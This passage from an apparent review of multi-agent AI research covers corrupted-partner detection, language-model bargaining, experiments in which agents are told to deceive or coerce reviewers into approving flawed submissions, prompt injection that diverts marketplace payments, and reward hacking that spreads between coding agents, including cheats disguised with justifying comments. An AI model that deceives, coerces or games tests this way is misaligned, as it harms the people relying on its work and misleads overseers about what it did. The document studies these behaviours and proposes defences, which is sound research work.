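A simple game shows how much an agent can gain by recognising its partner's type. Two players each choose one of two actions and score 1 whenever their choices match. A loyal partner always makes an agreed choice, and a corrupted partner tries to avoid a match. If the agent makes the agreed choice, it averages 1 with a loyal partner and 0 with a corrupted one. If it chooses at random, it averages 1/2 with either. When the two types are equally likely, an agent that never updates its prior about its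 partner can average at most 1/2. An agent that soon recognises its partner can average nearly 3/4 by making the agreed choice with a loyal partner and choosing at random with a corrupted one.

Bayes' rule requires a model of how each type acts, which a deployed agent does not have. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the types from games in which they knew which member, if any, was corrupted. Half the training games had no corrupted member and the rest had exactly one.

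They tested the method in a 100-round matching game, a foraging game with four agents, and a StarCraft battle where one of four soldiers might be corrupted. After fixing the team's behaviour, they trained a new adversary against it and let the adversary control each member in turn. In all three games, the team under attack scored close to the highest possible result and about as well as a version that was told which members were corrupted. When nobody was corrupted, it did about as well as a team trained in the ordinary way. Averaged over several kinds of failure, including random actions and false observations, its scores were 5.81 per cent above the alternatives in the matching game, 5.88 per cent in foraging and 25.45 per cent in StarCraft.

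In these tests, the adversary moved forward as if to help the soldiers trained with the *ex ante* aim. Two injured soldiers then fell back, apparently expecting it to cover them, and left a weaker soldier exposed to enemy fire. The team trained with the *ex interim* aim retreated and shielded its injured members despite the adversary.

The researchers restricted the adversary in other ways. It controlled at most one member and could not switch to another during a game. It also could not block teammates in the foraging game or shoot them in StarCraft. Li and colleagues also prove that in the long run the *ex interim* aim does at least as well as the *ex ante* one, but the proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types. An exploiter that acts like a loyal partner while it waits would prevent that convergence.

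The prior, or how common the designer assumes each kind of partner will be, matters here too. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) avoids having to choose one by training an agent against the mixture of partners that is worst for it. In cooking tasks, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained by self-play and two other common methods. The method still requires a set of partners from which to form the worst mixture.

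### A clean record that proves nothing

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what any team can learn about corrupted members. In its model, a central controller announces a plan for the whole team. An unknown group of members sees the plan and may secretly replace its own part of it. The controller sees only its plan, the resulting reward and the next state.

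Let W(π) be the least that policy π can earn on average whatever the corrupted members do, and let v* be the highest such value. Sun and Wang define security regret over K games as the sum of v* − W(πₖ), where πₖ is the policy used in game k. They split it into two parts:

security regret = Σ (v* − mₖ) + Σ (mₖ − W(πₖ)).

Here mₖ is the expected reward given what the corrupted members actually did. The first sum measures how far the team's results fell below the best guaranteed value. The second measures how much worse the corrupted members could have made those results.

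Suppose two plans, A and B, each give a reward of 1 when everyone follows them. In one possible world, a corrupted robot could reduce A's reward to 0 but could not affect B's. In another, the reverse is true. If the robot always follows instructions, the controller receives a reward of 1 in every game in both worlds, so it can never distinguish them. Its security regret then grows by at least 1/2 per game in one of the worlds, whatever mixture of plans it uses.

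Sun and Wang prove the general result with a pair of such cases. They also give a learning method for which the expected first sum grows only with the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. If the corrupted members always do their worst, the second sum is zero and the team gradually learns to protect itself. A constant saboteur is therefore easier to defend against than one that has not yet attacked. The method works without identifying which members are corrupted.

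Choosing plans at random can be essential if the attacker must act without seeing the team's plan, but it gains the team nothing if the attacker sees the plan first. So a hospital that checks deliveries at random should not tell the supplier in advance which ones it will check. The theorem still applies, however, to what the supplier might do with a large prepayment that it has never received.

### Tracking assumptions instead of types

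Pedersen and Crandall, in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, offer an alternative to working out what type of partner an agent has. Their program, AlegAATr, has several ready-made behaviours and monitors whether the assumptions behind each one still hold. For repeated games it has six:

| Behaviour | What it does | Main assumption about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Coop | Always cooperates | It wants to cooperate and does no harm in return |
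| Coop-Punish | Cooperates, but punishes a partner that gains by defecting | Punishment will make it cooperate |
| Bully-Punish | Demands the efficient outcome best for itself and punishes refusal | It will give way |
| Bullied | Accepts the efficient outcome best for the partner | It insists on that outcome and does no further harm |
| Maxmin | Plays for its security value | It tries to make the agent's payoff as small as possible |
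| CFR | Plays an equilibrium of a single round | It considers only the current round |

Small programs called checkers score each assumption between 0, for false, and 1, for true. AlegAATr then predicts what each behaviour would earn:

predicted payoff = η(x, s) · U(s).

U(s) is the payoff the behaviour should earn in situation s if its assumptions hold, x is the list of checker scores, and η is a correction factor learned from practice games, some of which violated the assumptions. For example, if cooperation should earn 60 a round and the correction factor is 0.4, the predicted payoff is 60 × 0.4 = 24 a round. The simplest version of AlegAATr uses the behaviour with the highest predicted payoff.

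In one Prisoner's Dilemma, AlegAATr's partner defected for ten rounds and then switched to conditional cooperation. AlegAATr detected the switch at once and began to cooperate. It adapts quickly because the checkers measure what is happening now, so it does not have to overturn an estimate of the partner's type built up over earlier rounds.

Pedersen and Crandall compared AlegAATr with three other algorithms in three games of 20 rounds. One of the three algorithms, BBL, estimates which behaviour the partner is using and responds to it, so it is close to the type-based approach. Another, S++, had come first in an earlier comparison of 25 algorithms. Overall, AlegAATr earned significantly more than each of the three.

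A second experiment used five games of 50 rounds and a simpler AlegAATr with six checkers instead of 19. Its advantage over BBL came mostly from games against copies of itself, where its normalised payoff was 0.21 higher. The difference was 0.02 against partners from its training and against other learners, and zero against non-learning partners that it had not trained with. In a study with 33 people, AlegAATr and BBL did about equally well. Tracking assumptions therefore seems to help two similar agents reach cooperation, but there is little evidence that it works better with strangers than using beliefs about partners' types.

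The ad hoc teamwork test was a chase game in which four predators had to surround their prey. AlegAATr controlled one predator and chose among three behaviours. It did as well as the three best fixed strategies and better than four others. One of those top strategies was also one of AlegAATr's three behaviours, so always using it would have worked equally well, but the designer would have had to know in advance which one to pick.

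In a third test, a simulated robot had to arrange blocks on a table and could ask a bystander for help. Some training runs included a bystander who moved blocks to hinder the robot. The reported evaluation used only bystanders who did everything the robot asked, helped with some problems, or ignored the robot, so it does not show how the robot would respond to sabotage.

AlegAATr can also exploit a partner that is cooperating with it. When two copies played the Prisoner's Dilemma, one cooperated for several rounds and then tried Bully-Punish because it predicted a higher payoff. It resumed cooperating only when its partner retaliated. Against partners that did not resist, it learned to keep bullying. A hospital that wanted to deal fairly with small suppliers would have to rule this behaviour out, since AlegAATr selects behaviours by the agent's own payoff.

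Checkers would not protect the hospital from a supplier that waits for a large order to cheat, because they cannot test beforehand whether it will still deliver when much more money is at stake.

However, one useful assumption the hospital could check in advance is that the proposed deal complies with its rules. It could do this by reading the proposal, without knowing the supplier's intentions. A failed check would have to block the deal rather than just lower its predicted payoff.

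### What the simulated partners cannot do

As in the cooperative simulations, most of these partners cannot learn from the agent. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, tested an agent with unfamiliar teammates and opponents together, which is closer to a real market than a purely cooperative game is. Training with randomly sampled tasks and strategies raised the agent's win rate in unfamiliar StarCraft battles from 52 to 82 per cent. But the study assumes that the other agents follow a fixed scheme whatever the agent does.

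Li and colleagues' adversary adapts to its target during training, and it learned to mislead. But its advantage lasts for one game in which every point counts equally, so it has little reason to help for a long time and then betray the team once for a much larger prize. Researchers could create that incentive by raising the stakes during play and letting the partner keep what it takes.

A partner that proposes joint wrongdoing is harder to add, because these experiments define hostility by the team's score. Li and colleagues' adversary gains exactly what the team loses, and Sun and Wang measure security by the same reward the team is trying to earn. A detector trained on the hospital's score for price and delivery would have no basis for flagging the split order, and GRILL would treat the order as a shared goal and pursue it. An experiment with such a partner needs a measure of harm that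 neither agent's reward includes.

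## Experiments on how language-model agents cooperate with and influence one another

The simulated partners described so far communicated through their moves or simple signals. Language-model agents can also explain, bargain, argue and lie in ordinary language, and experiments measure how their partners respond.

### Two agents with half a map each

Even agents that share a goal often work together badly. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models available in 2025 on 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and had at most 50 turns. Nobody told them how to describe a square or a direction. A separate model then extracted the agreed route from their conversation.

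The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left from the last valid position. Two agents that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75.

About half of the models scored almost perfectly when working alone with the whole maze visible. When a single model received both half-maps, about a third did significantly worse. Nearly all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves than they had alone. The drop was especially large in small models trained to imitate bigger ones.

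One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because one gave coordinates row first and the other read them column first. The mistake was hard to spot because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. The Hanabi agents failed for much the same reason, but a language model can state its conventions. OpenAI's o3 did so in its opening message, defining its coordinates, naming the starting square and asking for the information it lacked. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In the conversation the researchers reproduce, o3 spoke second and partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

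A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, even though a weak model took over straight afterwards. Bringing in o3 later helped less. The hospital's purchasing agent could likewise state at the start what it means by a case, a delivery date and a total price. If two well-meaning agents can misunderstand each other as easily as they did in the maze, a botched order is weak evidence that the supplier meant to cheat.

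### Compromise with experts and saboteurs

Larger teams have a different weakness, a tendency to compromise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and one member knew the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. The team's ranking had 56 per cent more error than that member's own. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and the figure was 59 per cent. In a similar task about a crash on the moon, the corresponding figures were 79 and 82 per cent.

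The transcripts suggest that compromise contributed to this. Other members often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own, and on the moon task, teams that compromised more did worse. Teams of eight also did worse, relative to their expert, than teams of two or four.

The paper reports that teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning than an ideal team that always follows the right member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ideal team would score 47.5 per cent, while the actual team scored 28 per cent and its best single member scored 29. On four of the five tests, the team came within two points of its best member. The teams therefore wasted some of their members' knowledge in discussion, but they rarely did much worse than their strongest model.

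Pappu and colleagues then gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. No other member had expert knowledge. The team did only slightly worse, and the researchers suggest that compromise diluted the saboteur's view as it had diluted the expert's. The ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small, old models, and the saboteur had only one crude aim.

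This protection also requires other members who can outvote the saboteur. A deal between two agents has no such members, so an agent that habitually compromises rewards extreme claims. Suppose the hospital's agent offers $50 for a case, and the supplier would accept $60. If the supplier's agent says so and they meet halfway, the hospital pays $55. If the supplier's agent instead claims it cannot go below $90 and they meet halfway, the hospital pays $70.

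### Exploitation in markets and bargaining

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to study such dealings on a larger scale. Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's benefit from an order was

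U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the items wanted, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable order at $18 is worth $22 to the customer, and an unsuitable one at the same price loses $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when they received only the three best matches for each request. In a separate test with an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results.

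The researchers also let some businesses manipulate their descriptions with false credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator.

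A business could also win by replying first, without manipulating anyone. Every model chose the first offer it received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and most almost never chose the third. The customer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that stops at the first offer cannot check whether they are. The hospital's agent could avoid this problem by collecting several quotes before considering any of them. No agent in this market learned from earlier deals, so the experiment could not include an exploiter that waits before acting.

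Agents can also lose money through plain error. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a buyer that valued an item at 41.4 and agreed to pay 55, although it had recommended rejecting the offer in its private explanation. In another negotiation, between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, a false claim about the seller's cost prevented a deal. The seller's real cost was 22.4, but it turned down 26, which would have left it 3.6 better off and the buyer 0.6 better off. These two cases were chosen as illustrations and do not show how often such outcomes occur.

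Theories of ad hoc teamwork assume that an agent that understands its partner will respond well to it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models often understand their partner but fail to respond well. When told what its partner wanted, an agent described those preferences accurately and early in its reasoning, but did not reliably get a better deal. The opening offers influenced the final agreement much more than either side's preferences did. A better method for inferring a supplier's goals might therefore gain the hospital little unless its agent also learned how to use that information.

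A seller's agent may become less honest if its owner trains it to earn more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the models did not exploit private information as fully as game theory predicts, although one Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its bargaining gains, it became a stronger and less honest bargainer, even though the reward did not mention lying. Training buyer and seller together favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than before training. A hospital that has dealt with honest agents so far therefore cannot assume that the next version of a supplier's agent will be honest too.

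An agent can lose out even when its partner is honest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's staff. They made 186 deals worth over $4,000, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two of the market's four versions, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger model did better and that the people who lost out did not notice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents face significant losses against stronger ones. Better bargaining is not in itself exploitation, but a principal who judges deals by satisfaction alone may not notice either one.

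### Persuasion, deception and coercion

A bad price harms only the principal. An agent that approves something it should have rejected may also harm other people. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent, the influencer, could deliberately change what another agent, the target, does. They distinguish these methods:

- Persuasion gives the target information, arguments or framings that make it prefer the requested action, without lies or threats.
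- Deception gives the target false information, so that it decides on a mistaken view of the facts.
- Coercion threatens and imposes costs, so that the target acts to avoid them.

They built five environments:

- Compliance review: the influencer seeks approval for a software feature that breaks EU data-protection rules.
- Code review: it submits code with a known flaw.
- Methodology review: it submits a research report that departs from the published plan without disclosing this.
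- Scheduling: two assistants negotiate a meeting time for managers of equal rank.
- Shared research: two agents work on the same research problem and post their findings on a forum.

In the three review environments, the right decision was to reject the submission. The reviewer could read the relevant rules and the submission, and the code reviewer could also run tests. Six models served as influencers and three as reviewers. The researchers planned 100 runs for each combination of models, scenario and condition. The scheduling environment used the same models.

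In the baseline runs, the influencer presented its submission neutrally and accepted the reviewer's decision. In the treatment runs, the researchers instructed it to win approval by one of the three methods. For coercion, they also gave it the power to damage the reviewer's record or a named person's career.

Smith and colleagues then calculated the change in the approval rate in two ways. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the baseline runs and all the treatment runs, including those in which the influencer refused. The effect given an attempt is the same difference, but counting only treatment runs in which the influencer used the assigned method and did not break certain other instructions, such as the ban on changing the submission. Suppose an influencer makes threats in half of its runs, and the approval rate rises by 30 percentage points in those runs but not in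 the others. The effect given an attempt is then 30 points, and the effect of the instruction is 15.

| Method | Effect of the instruction | Effect given an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31.2 points | +35.5 points |
| Persuasion | +18.9 points | +17.7 points |
| Coercion | +5.7 points | +15.0 points |

These figures combine the three review environments, where reviewers approved about 8 per cent of submissions at baseline. The two coercion estimates differ so much largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 per cent of its coercion runs.

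The effect of the instruction is the more reliable comparison because it depends only on what the researchers told the influencer to do. The other estimate selects runs by how the influencer behaved, and models that agree to make threats may differ from the rest in other ways. To avoid this selection, Smith and colleagues also divided the effect of the instruction by the increase in the share of runs containing an attempt. This gives 0.314/0.753, or about 42 points, for deception and 0.059/0.616, or about 10 points, for coercion. The method assumes that the instruction affects the reviewer only through the attempt, which was not quite true. Correcting for this gave about 36 and 6 points, so 15 points is probably too high for coercion.

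The size of the effect also depended on the task. The instruction to deceive raised approvals by 37 points in compliance review, 31 in code review and 14 in methodology review. Persuasion raised them by 16, 27 and 10 points, respectively. Coercion had no detectable effect in compliance review but raised approvals by 14 points in code review and 9 in methodology review.

Although the instructions forbade invention, the influencers made false claims in 57 per cent of the persuasion runs in the review environments, compared with 3.5 per cent at baseline. Much of what the experiment counts as persuasion was therefore partly deception. Excluding those runs, the effect given an attempt is still nearly 18 points, so argument without a detected false claim also worked.

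### A meeting time and a research direction

In the scheduling test, each assistant saw only its own manager's calendar. Each manager's preferred hour clashed with an important commitment on the other's calendar, and only one hour suited both. The influencer scored 1 for its preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for one that clashed with an important commitment or for no meeting.

| Condition | Influencer's preferred hour | No meeting agreed | Influencer's average score |
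|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

At baseline, the assistants nearly always found the hour that suited both. Persuasion got the influencer its preferred hour much more often, but failed negotiations roughly cancelled the gain. Only deception clearly benefited the influencer. The coercion runs were limited to eight messages instead of twelve and did not allow the influencer to compromise, so their result is not directly comparable.

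Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted persuasion far better than deception. Under persuasion, it gave up the disputed hour in about 1 per cent of runs and usually offered the hour that suited both managers. When it was deceived about the other manager's situation, it gave up the disputed hour in 53 per cent of runs.

In the shared-research test, the influencer had a hidden goal of making its colleague switch to another line of work. It could act only by posting on the forum, and it was instructed not to invent facts. A grading model read the colleague's record and judged whether the colleague's work had moved substantially towards the influencer's goal. The hidden goal raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 influenced another copy of itself. Several other influencers had little or no measurable effect.

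Changing direction is often good research practice, so the colleague may not have done anything wrong by its own standards. The harm came from the influencer's selective reporting. The influencer rarely made things up, so checking each post for accuracy would have caught little of the harm.

### Instructions, extra chances and changing models

Smith and colleagues told the influencers to influence, so the results measure what these models can do when asked, not how often they would do it unprompted. The results are still relevant to the hospital, because a dishonest supplier could give its sales agent the same instructions.

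The treatment runs also gave reviewers more chances to approve. A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision, whereas a treatment run continued after a rejection until the reviewer approved or each side had sent four messages. A reviewer that wrongly approved 8 per cent of the time, deciding afresh on each of four occasions, would approve at least once in about 28 per cent of runs (1 − 0.92⁴). That 20-point rise, without any influence, is slightly larger than the measured effect of persuasion.

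Real reviewers do not decide afresh each time, and two results suggest that the extra chances explain only part of the effects. The coercion runs in compliance review had the same extra chances, but approvals did not rise. Reviewers may also have become stricter under threat, however. Persuasion and deception runs followed the same rule, so that rule does not readily explain why deception raised approvals by 12 points more than persuasion did. The ranking of those two methods is therefore better supported than the exact size of either effect. A baseline in which the influencer neutrally resubmits its proposal after each rejection would measure the effect of the extra chances directly.

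The reviewers were also weaker than they could have been. Two of the three were relatively small models, and all three ran with reasoning switched off, while the influencers reasoned at a medium setting. Smith and colleagues ran the review and scheduling tests in August and September 2026 on models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may be better both at catching false claims and at inventing them. The researchers also did not control for the possibility that the influencers recognised they were in a test.

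The experiments involved one influencer and one target at a time. Agents can also copy a colleague's cheating, or conform to a group, when nobody is trying to influence them.

### Checking facts instead of tone

When reviewers rejected a submission after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases, and in 77 per cent they said it had no bearing on their assessment. No reviewer that approved a submission after a threat gave the threat as its reason. A rule such as "distrust a partner that puts pressure on you" would therefore guard mainly against the least effective method, which reviewers already resisted.

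A partner's tone is little help in spotting a false statement, which can be as calm and polite as a true one. The partner may also sound sincere because it is honestly mistaken. Practitioners who advised on the compliance test said that people who submit a faulty feature usually believe it follows the rules or regard it as a grey area. Asking the partner whether it lied is also unreliable. When the researchers later asked the influencers about their own statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims only 18 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

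An independent check avoids these problems because it tests the claim instead of the speaker, but it has to use a source that the partner does not control. The hospital's agent could ask the manufacturer how much stock its distributors hold, or get two other quotes to see whether the price is reasonable. Smith and colleagues did not test such checks as a defence, so the case for them is an inference from which methods succeeded.

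Their code-review results show that making a check available is not enough. The reviewer could run a security test that exposed the flaw, yet the instruction to deceive still raised approvals by 31 points. In many of the approvals without a detected false claim, the reviewer relied partly on statements about how the company would use the code. The influencer could not have known whether these were true, but the reviewer repeated them as facts. A better procedure would block approval if a test failed, whatever the author said about it, and would treat any claim that nobody can check as unproved. The reviewer could then ask whether it would still approve the code without those claims. Developers have also begun to write rules about how much weight a model should give to messages from other agents.

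The hospital's agent could use the same procedure for the stranger's claim that only 40 cases remain, by asking whether the order would still make sense at that price if the claim were false. If not, it would verify the figure or buy elsewhere. But the procedure would not stop the split order, because every fact the supplier's agent gave was true. The agent has to check that proposal against the hospital's approval rule, which it can do without judging whether its partner is truthful.

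## Experiments on misconduct spreading between language-model agents

An agent that knows a rule may still break it after seeing another agent do so. In the experiments on persuasion and deception, one agent tried to change another's decision. Most agents in the experiments below had no such aim and just worked where others could see the results.

### A shared record with a cheat in it

Coding agents often build on each other's code, so they can see any shortcuts the others take. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads this way. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results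 below are for that model unless another is named.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct solution anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

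When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

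The cheats in those teams arose naturally, so part of the difference may be because a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid avoided this in later experiments by planting the records. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 44 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 96 per cent when it contained one and all of them when it contained three. A single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

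The cheating rate without any example was 44 per cent instead of 7, probably because the team instructions included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be marked as accepted. The sentence was true and did not lift the ban on cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid also attributes the cheating in the first round of the team experiment to this sentence. A third of agents cheated in that round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

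### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may suggest to other agents that the team tolerates cheating, regardless of the instructions. Or it may simply show an agent that has failed the faulty test how to pass it.

The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was the same. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid then scored the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 (like a model working alone) to 1 (like a model explicitly told it may cheat). The score was 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with an unlabelled one, but the margins of error overlap.

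Permission does not fully explain the copying, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat and the reviewer's verdict, 59 cheated. The agents could run the visible tests themselves and confirm that a rejected cheat would pass.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and they call for different remedies. Correcting a label removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting the code from the record would remove both, but Vaid did not test this. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

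The hospital could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its purchasing agents share an order log, and the ordering software marks every order under $10,000 as approved. If one agent splits a $14,000 order into two smaller ones, the others see both marked as approved and can learn, without any supplier suggesting it, that splitting an order avoids the wait for the manager.

### From one problem to the next

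Agents that have cheated once may cheat again without a new example. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so the notes carried over little of the effect.

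Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

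Seeing honest teammates fail may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Agents can apparently learn from their teammates' failures that honest work will not pass.

When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, compared with 70 per cent in the two-problem experiment, where the first cheat had been marked as accepted. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the "accepted" label may not be the reason.

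### Honest warnings

An honest agent can slow the spread by posting a warning in the team chat that names the faulty test and the rule. Vaid tested this using an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, and 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

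Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat was unlabelled. The position of the warning may also matter. When an honest agent left a note above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

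Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then. In the hospital, the software could keep an order pending until a check for related orders to the same supplier finishes. Other agents would then not see a split order marked approved before anyone could object.

### Models that copy and models that refuse

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models in Vaid's experiments. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so its refusal to cheat was not due to a lack of skill.

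An earlier Claude model did much worse in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026; not the Hu who proposed Other-Play). To produce agents that cheat, the researchers first trained small open models on documents about the testing software, then rewarded them for passing tests they could cheat on. One model learned to add a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes. Another learned to end the test program early and signal success.

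The researchers then showed three, five or ten of these agents' submissions to another model before it solved a different problem. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check that the trick could not fool. These are the rates for the configuration-file trick:

| Model shown the examples | Three examples | Ten examples |
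|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The two studies do not show that one company's models are generally more honest than another's. Claude Opus 4.7 copied readily while GPT-5.5 hardly did, yet in Vaid's experiments a newer Claude refused and several OpenAI models cheated. The tasks also differed. Vaid's instructions banned cheating, whereas Hu and colleagues included no such rule in their prompt and told the model that each example had "PASSED the automated grader". A low rate can also mean that a model could not work out how to use the trick.

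A model that rarely copies another agent's shortcut on its first attempt may do so after its own honest work fails. Hu and colleagues let models revise their code after seeing why it had failed. Among the problems where the first attempt failed, GPT-5.5 then cheated on 15 per cent with three examples of the configuration-file trick and on 25 per cent with ten. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 48 and 44 per cent, respectively.

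### When a cheat outlives its source

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, each of which learned from the passing submissions of the one before. Only the first agent in the chain saw the work of the model trained to cheat. Whether the cheat spread further depended on the propagation factor

R = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the probability that it passes when none is. If cheats are a small fraction x of the passing submissions, an agent sees one with probability about kx. It therefore cheats with probability about kxθ, and dividing by u gives the new fraction of cheats among passing submissions. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

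For example, suppose an agent sees five examples and, when just one of them is a cheat, copies it 10 per cent of the time. If the agent solves 80 per cent of problems honestly, R is 5 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.6, and cheats gradually become rarer. If it solves only 40 per cent honestly, R is 1.25 and cheats become more common. The same agent can therefore spread misconduct on hard problems but not on easy ones. The formula assumes that agents draw their examples at random and respond to them in a stable way.

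Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of problems. On problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later agents hid the early exit inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, although nobody had asked them to make the cheat convincing. The comments became more persuasive along the chain. A fresh copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated 15 per cent of the time after seeing ten submissions from the original cheating model, and 83 per cent of the time after seeing ten from the sixth agent in the chain.

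Asking an agent to check whether its own code bypassed the tests reduced cheating for every model tested. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, although most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the weak tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### A minority that never changes its mind

A few agents can also shift a group by repeating one decision, good or bad. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested this with groups of 12 agents that monitored security alerts. Each agent had to either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced up to six agents in a group with committed agents that always dismissed alerts.

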